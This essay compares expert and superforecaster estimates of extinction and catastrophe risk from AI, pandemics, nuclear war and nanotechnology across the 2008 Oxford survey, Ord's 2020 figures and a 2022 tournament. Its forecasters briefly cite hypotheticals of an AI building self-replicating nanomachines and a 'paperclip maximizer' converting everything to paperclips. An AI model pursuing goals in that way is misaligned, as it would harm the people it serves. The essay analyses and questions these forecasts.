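| 2008 line | 2022 counterpart | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | None | |
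| Superintelligent AI | AI | 2022 covers AI of any kind |
| All wars | None | 2022 covers only nuclear weapons |
| Engineered pandemic | Engineered pathogens | 2008 counts only the biggest outbreak |
| Nuclear wars | Nuclear weapons | 2022 probably includes terrorism |
| Nanotech accident | None | |
| Natural pandemic | Natural pathogens | 2008 counts only the biggest outbreak |
| Nuclear terrorism | Probably part of nuclear weapons | |

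Four of the eight risks in the 2008 ranking have their own counterparts in the 2022 ranking. Nuclear terrorism probably belongs with nuclear weapons, though at 0.03% its placement hardly matters. The three risks with no counterpart matter much more, because they include nanotechnology weapons, which tied for first place in 2008, and all wars, which came third. Their medians add up to 9.5%, half of the 19% that respondents gave for extinction from any cause.

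The tournament also had a category for causes without human involvement, which the 2008 survey lacked. This category excluded natural pathogens, as *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* points out, so it covered dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Nanotechnology still came up in the teams' discussions of AI, which Hadshar quotes. One team recalled "grey goo", Drexler's idea of tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, and asked what would stop an advanced AI from building them. Another doubted that an AI could make and release enough of them to kill a tenth of humanity. The 2008 survey had listed nanotechnology as a separate risk, but by 2022 these forecasters were treating it as one of the tools an AI might use.

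### Order, level and share

The table below compares the four matched lines. It also includes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020). These are one author's judgement and cover existential catastrophe by 2120, which is a wider outcome over a longer period.

| Risk | 2008 survey | Ord, 2020 | 2022 experts | 2022 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
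| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | 19% | 16.7% | 6% | 1% |

The first three columns have the same order: AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, natural pandemics. The superforecasters also put AI first and natural pandemics last, but ranked nuclear war above engineered pandemics. Two random rankings of four risks would match exactly about 4% of the time (1 in 24). But people who know that natural pandemics have never caused human extinction will nearly always rank them last, which leaves only six likely orders. Second and third place among the 2022 experts also depend on very few specialists.

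The estimated probabilities agree much less well than the rankings. The 2022 experts' medians for AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons are 50% to 60% of the 2008 figures. The superforecasters' medians are about 1/13 of the 2008 figures for AI and nuclear weapons, and 1/200 for engineered pathogens.

The ratio of AI to nuclear extinction risk hardly changed between the two surveys. AI was 5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction in the 2008 medians, and 5.5 times as likely in the experts' 2022 medians and 5.1 times in the superforecasters'. Ord thought AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agreed on the ratio, at roughly ten to one, but the figures in the same article don't support that.

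A third comparison divides the median for AI by the median for extinction from any cause.

| AI's share | 2008 survey | Ord, 2020 | 2022 experts | 2022 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the risk from any cause | 26% | 60% | 50% | 38% |
| Of the four matched risks added together | 62% | 75% | 66% | 82% |

The share is crude because it divides one median by another. The two medians for the 2022 experts also come from different people, so 50% is too high if the AI specialists were more worried than the other experts about extinction in general.

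But AI's share of the total risk depends less on who answered than its level does. Suppose a worried person gives AI 10% and extinction from any cause 20%, while a calm person gives 0.1% and 0.2%. Their levels differ by a factor of 100, but AI's share is half for both. Real people seem to differ partly in this way, since tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for the other risks too. Across the four columns, the highest level for AI is 26 times the lowest, but its highest share of the total is only 2.3 times the lowest.

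The second row of the table shows how much AI's share depends on which risks are listed. AI's share of the total rises from 26% among the 2008 respondents to 50% among the 2022 experts, but on the four matched risks alone it barely changes, from 62% to 66%. AI's share of the total was smaller in 2008 mainly because nanotechnology and non-nuclear war made up so much of it.

The superforecasters' four medians add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. The difference may come from dangers the organisers did not list, and may also come from adding medians, which need not sum to the median of the total.

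### The same comparison for catastrophe

The 2008 survey and the 2022 tournament used different death thresholds for catastrophe. The closest 2008 threshold was at least a billion deaths, about 15% of the people then alive, while the tournament's was 10% within five years. For AI and nuclear war, the 2008 respondents could also add up deaths over the full 92 years the survey covered.

| Risk | 2008, a billion dead | 2022 experts | 2022 superforecasters |
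|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | about 8% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.85% | 1% |

The order of the risks differs in every column. AI tied for last among the four risks in 2008, but came first among the 2022 experts and second among the superforecasters. The experts gave a higher figure than the 2008 respondents only for AI. The two rankings therefore agree only for extinction.

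The gap between the AI estimates for catastrophe and extinction also widened. In 2008 the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same. In 2022 the experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was under a fifth of theirs. For nuclear weapons, the experts' median for extinction in 2022 was about 7% of their median for catastrophe, close to the 2008 ratio of 10%.

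The wording may explain some of this. People tend to associate superintelligence with total defeat, but the tournament's question also covered ordinary AI. One team quoted by Hadshar attributed the danger from narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) to its use in war, pathogen research, energy, food supply and finance. A failure in these areas could kill hundreds of millions of people but leave billions alive.

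### What Ord's figures add

Ord made his estimates between the 2008 survey and the 2022 tournament, but they often fall outside the range of the two. His figures for AI and engineered pandemics are higher than anyone else's in the table. His figure for nuclear war is lower than the 2022 experts', which surprised a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The experts estimated the risk of extinction, which is narrower than the existential catastrophe Ord considered, so their figure should have been lower than his, but it was 5.5 times as high.

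Aird's database lists the rest of Ord's estimates. Ord gave climate change about 1 in 1,000, the same as nuclear war, supervolcanoes 1 in 10,000, and asteroids or comets 1 in a million. Nanotechnology is not listed separately and falls under "other anthropogenic risks", to which he gave about 1 in 50. This puts nanotechnology at no more than about 2%, below the 5% that the Oxford respondents gave nanotechnology weapons, even though Ord's estimates cover a wider outcome and have a later deadline.

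Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective or precise, because he meant them to show only the right order of magnitude. Even the order of magnitude is open to dispute. In a critical reply to the book, James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure, though Aird notes that Fodor considered only one route to disaster. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate as 0.0005%, probably because someone copied the fraction 0.0005 and added a percent sign.

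### Why the figures differ

The 2008 and 2022 rankings came from different people, using different methods and lists of risks, 14 years apart. Each of these changes would affect the numbers somewhat differently.

The tournament shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions under the same rules in the same months, yet their median estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight for AI and a hundred for engineered pathogens. The 2008 medians are less than twice the experts' for AI and exactly twice for engineered pandemics, so a change of respondents could account for the whole fall in the estimates between 2008 and 2022. It would also explain why the experts, who were recruited more like the Oxford audience, gave answers closer to the 2008 medians. Williams says that the organisers found some of the experts through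 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The methods differed greatly. Oxford respondents filled in one short form, while tournament participants typically spent dozens of hours, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters and experts in the tournament first discussed their forecasts in separate groups, then in a merged group.

Debate does not seem to explain why the estimates were lower than in 2008. Participants never debated extinction by pathogens, so the pathogen figures should have stayed closest to 2008 if debate were the cause. Instead, the experts' figure for engineered pathogens fell by about as much as their figures for AI and nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters' figure fell by far more. The superforecasters cut their figure about tenfold during the tournament, so they must have started at about 0.1%, already a twentieth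 of the 2008 median. Debate also changed few minds on AI. The effect of the rewards is harder to judge, because no comparable group answered the AI question without them.

The shorter list explains most of the change in AI's share, but not why the level for AI fell. Without a nanotechnology line, some respondents would have counted those deaths under AI, which should have raised the AI figure. The shorter list may have lowered the total, though. The 2022 experts' medians for the four matched risks add up to 57% of the 2008 sum for those risks, while their median for extinction from any cause is only 32% of the 2008 median. If the total had fallen in the same proportion as the matched risks, it would have been about 11% instead of 6%. Unpacking bias could account for the difference, since the 2008 form listed more risks.

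AI changed a great deal in the fourteen years between the surveys. One team pointed to four recent systems (PaLM, Minerva, AlphaCode and Imagen) which together could write text, solve mathematical problems, write programs and draw pictures. It thought most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered such abilities by 2022 very unlikely. If this progress had made people more afraid of extinction by AI in particular, the ratio of the AI figure to the nuclear war figure should have risen, but it stayed at about five. People may have come to expect advanced AI sooner but also to think its disasters less likely to cause extinction, so that the two changes cancelled out.

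The experts' higher figure for an AI catastrophe in 2022 looks like an effect of time, but it came from AI specialists, while most of the Oxford respondents in 2008 specialized in other things. The superforecasters rated every risk, and their catastrophe medians were lower than the 2008 ones by nearly the same factor for AI (2.3) and nuclear weapons (2.5).

The 2022 tournament didn't ask its participants about nanotechnology, so we can't separate the effect of time from the effect of the shorter list. The organisers may have left it out because fewer people feared it by then, in which case the list is shorter partly because of the time that had passed.

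We also can't tell how much of the difference between the 2008 and 2022 results comes from the passage of time and how much from who answered. Separating the two would take either the same respondents answering twice or a new group in 2022 filling in the 2008 form. Sandberg and Bostrom did not name their respondents, and many tournament participants used anonymous usernames, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone took part in both. The experiment within the tournament shows that different people can produce gaps of this size, but not how the Oxford respondents would have answered in 2022.

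### Is the agreement independent?

AI ranks first or joint first as an extinction risk in all four columns. This agreement is not strong support for the 2008 ranking, because the four groups did not reach it separately. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked to each other at length. Ord is the clearest example. He worked at the institute that ran the 2008 survey, spoke at its conference, and may have taken the survey himself.

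The tournament also had links to the Future of Humanity Institute. Three months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existing forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to existential risk. The institute published their paper in the same technical report series as the 2008 survey.

Participants had also come across many of the same arguments. In the pages that Hadshar quotes, one team reported that two members thought Yudkowsky, who gave the AI talk at Oxford, deserved little weight because he was overconfident and had made wrong predictions. Another team discussed the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. This closely resembles Bostrom's 2002 example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator.

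The organisers gave participants background information on the questions, including earlier expert estimates where they existed. It is not clear whether these included the 2008 medians. The institute knew of those medians by the time it published its results, because Hadshar and Williams both compared them with the tournament's figures. If participants saw the 5% for AI, it may have pulled their answers towards it, though the superforecasters' estimate was still 13 times lower.

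An invented example illustrates the effect of shared influences. Suppose that a group would rank AI first 80% of the time if AI were the most likely cause of extinction, and 40% of the time if it were not. If we start at even odds that AI is the most likely cause, one group ranking it first raises the odds to two to one. A second group that independently reached the same answer would raise them to four to one, but one that merely copied the first would leave them at two to one.

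The 2022 experts were more likely than the superforecasters to be repeating the 2008 ranking, because far more of them had ties to effective altruism and many already worked on existential risk. Of the four rankings, the superforecasters' is the best evidence that the 2008 order was more than one group's opinion, because they put AI first even though most were sceptical of the arguments for AI risk.

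The 2022 respondents chose among a few causes that the organisers had picked, and they had heard versions of the same case for AI as the Oxford audience. If that case is persuasive but mistaken, both groups could have erred in the same direction. By 2022 it would have been hard to find anyone who knew enough about AI risk to give a useful estimate but had never come across Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments.
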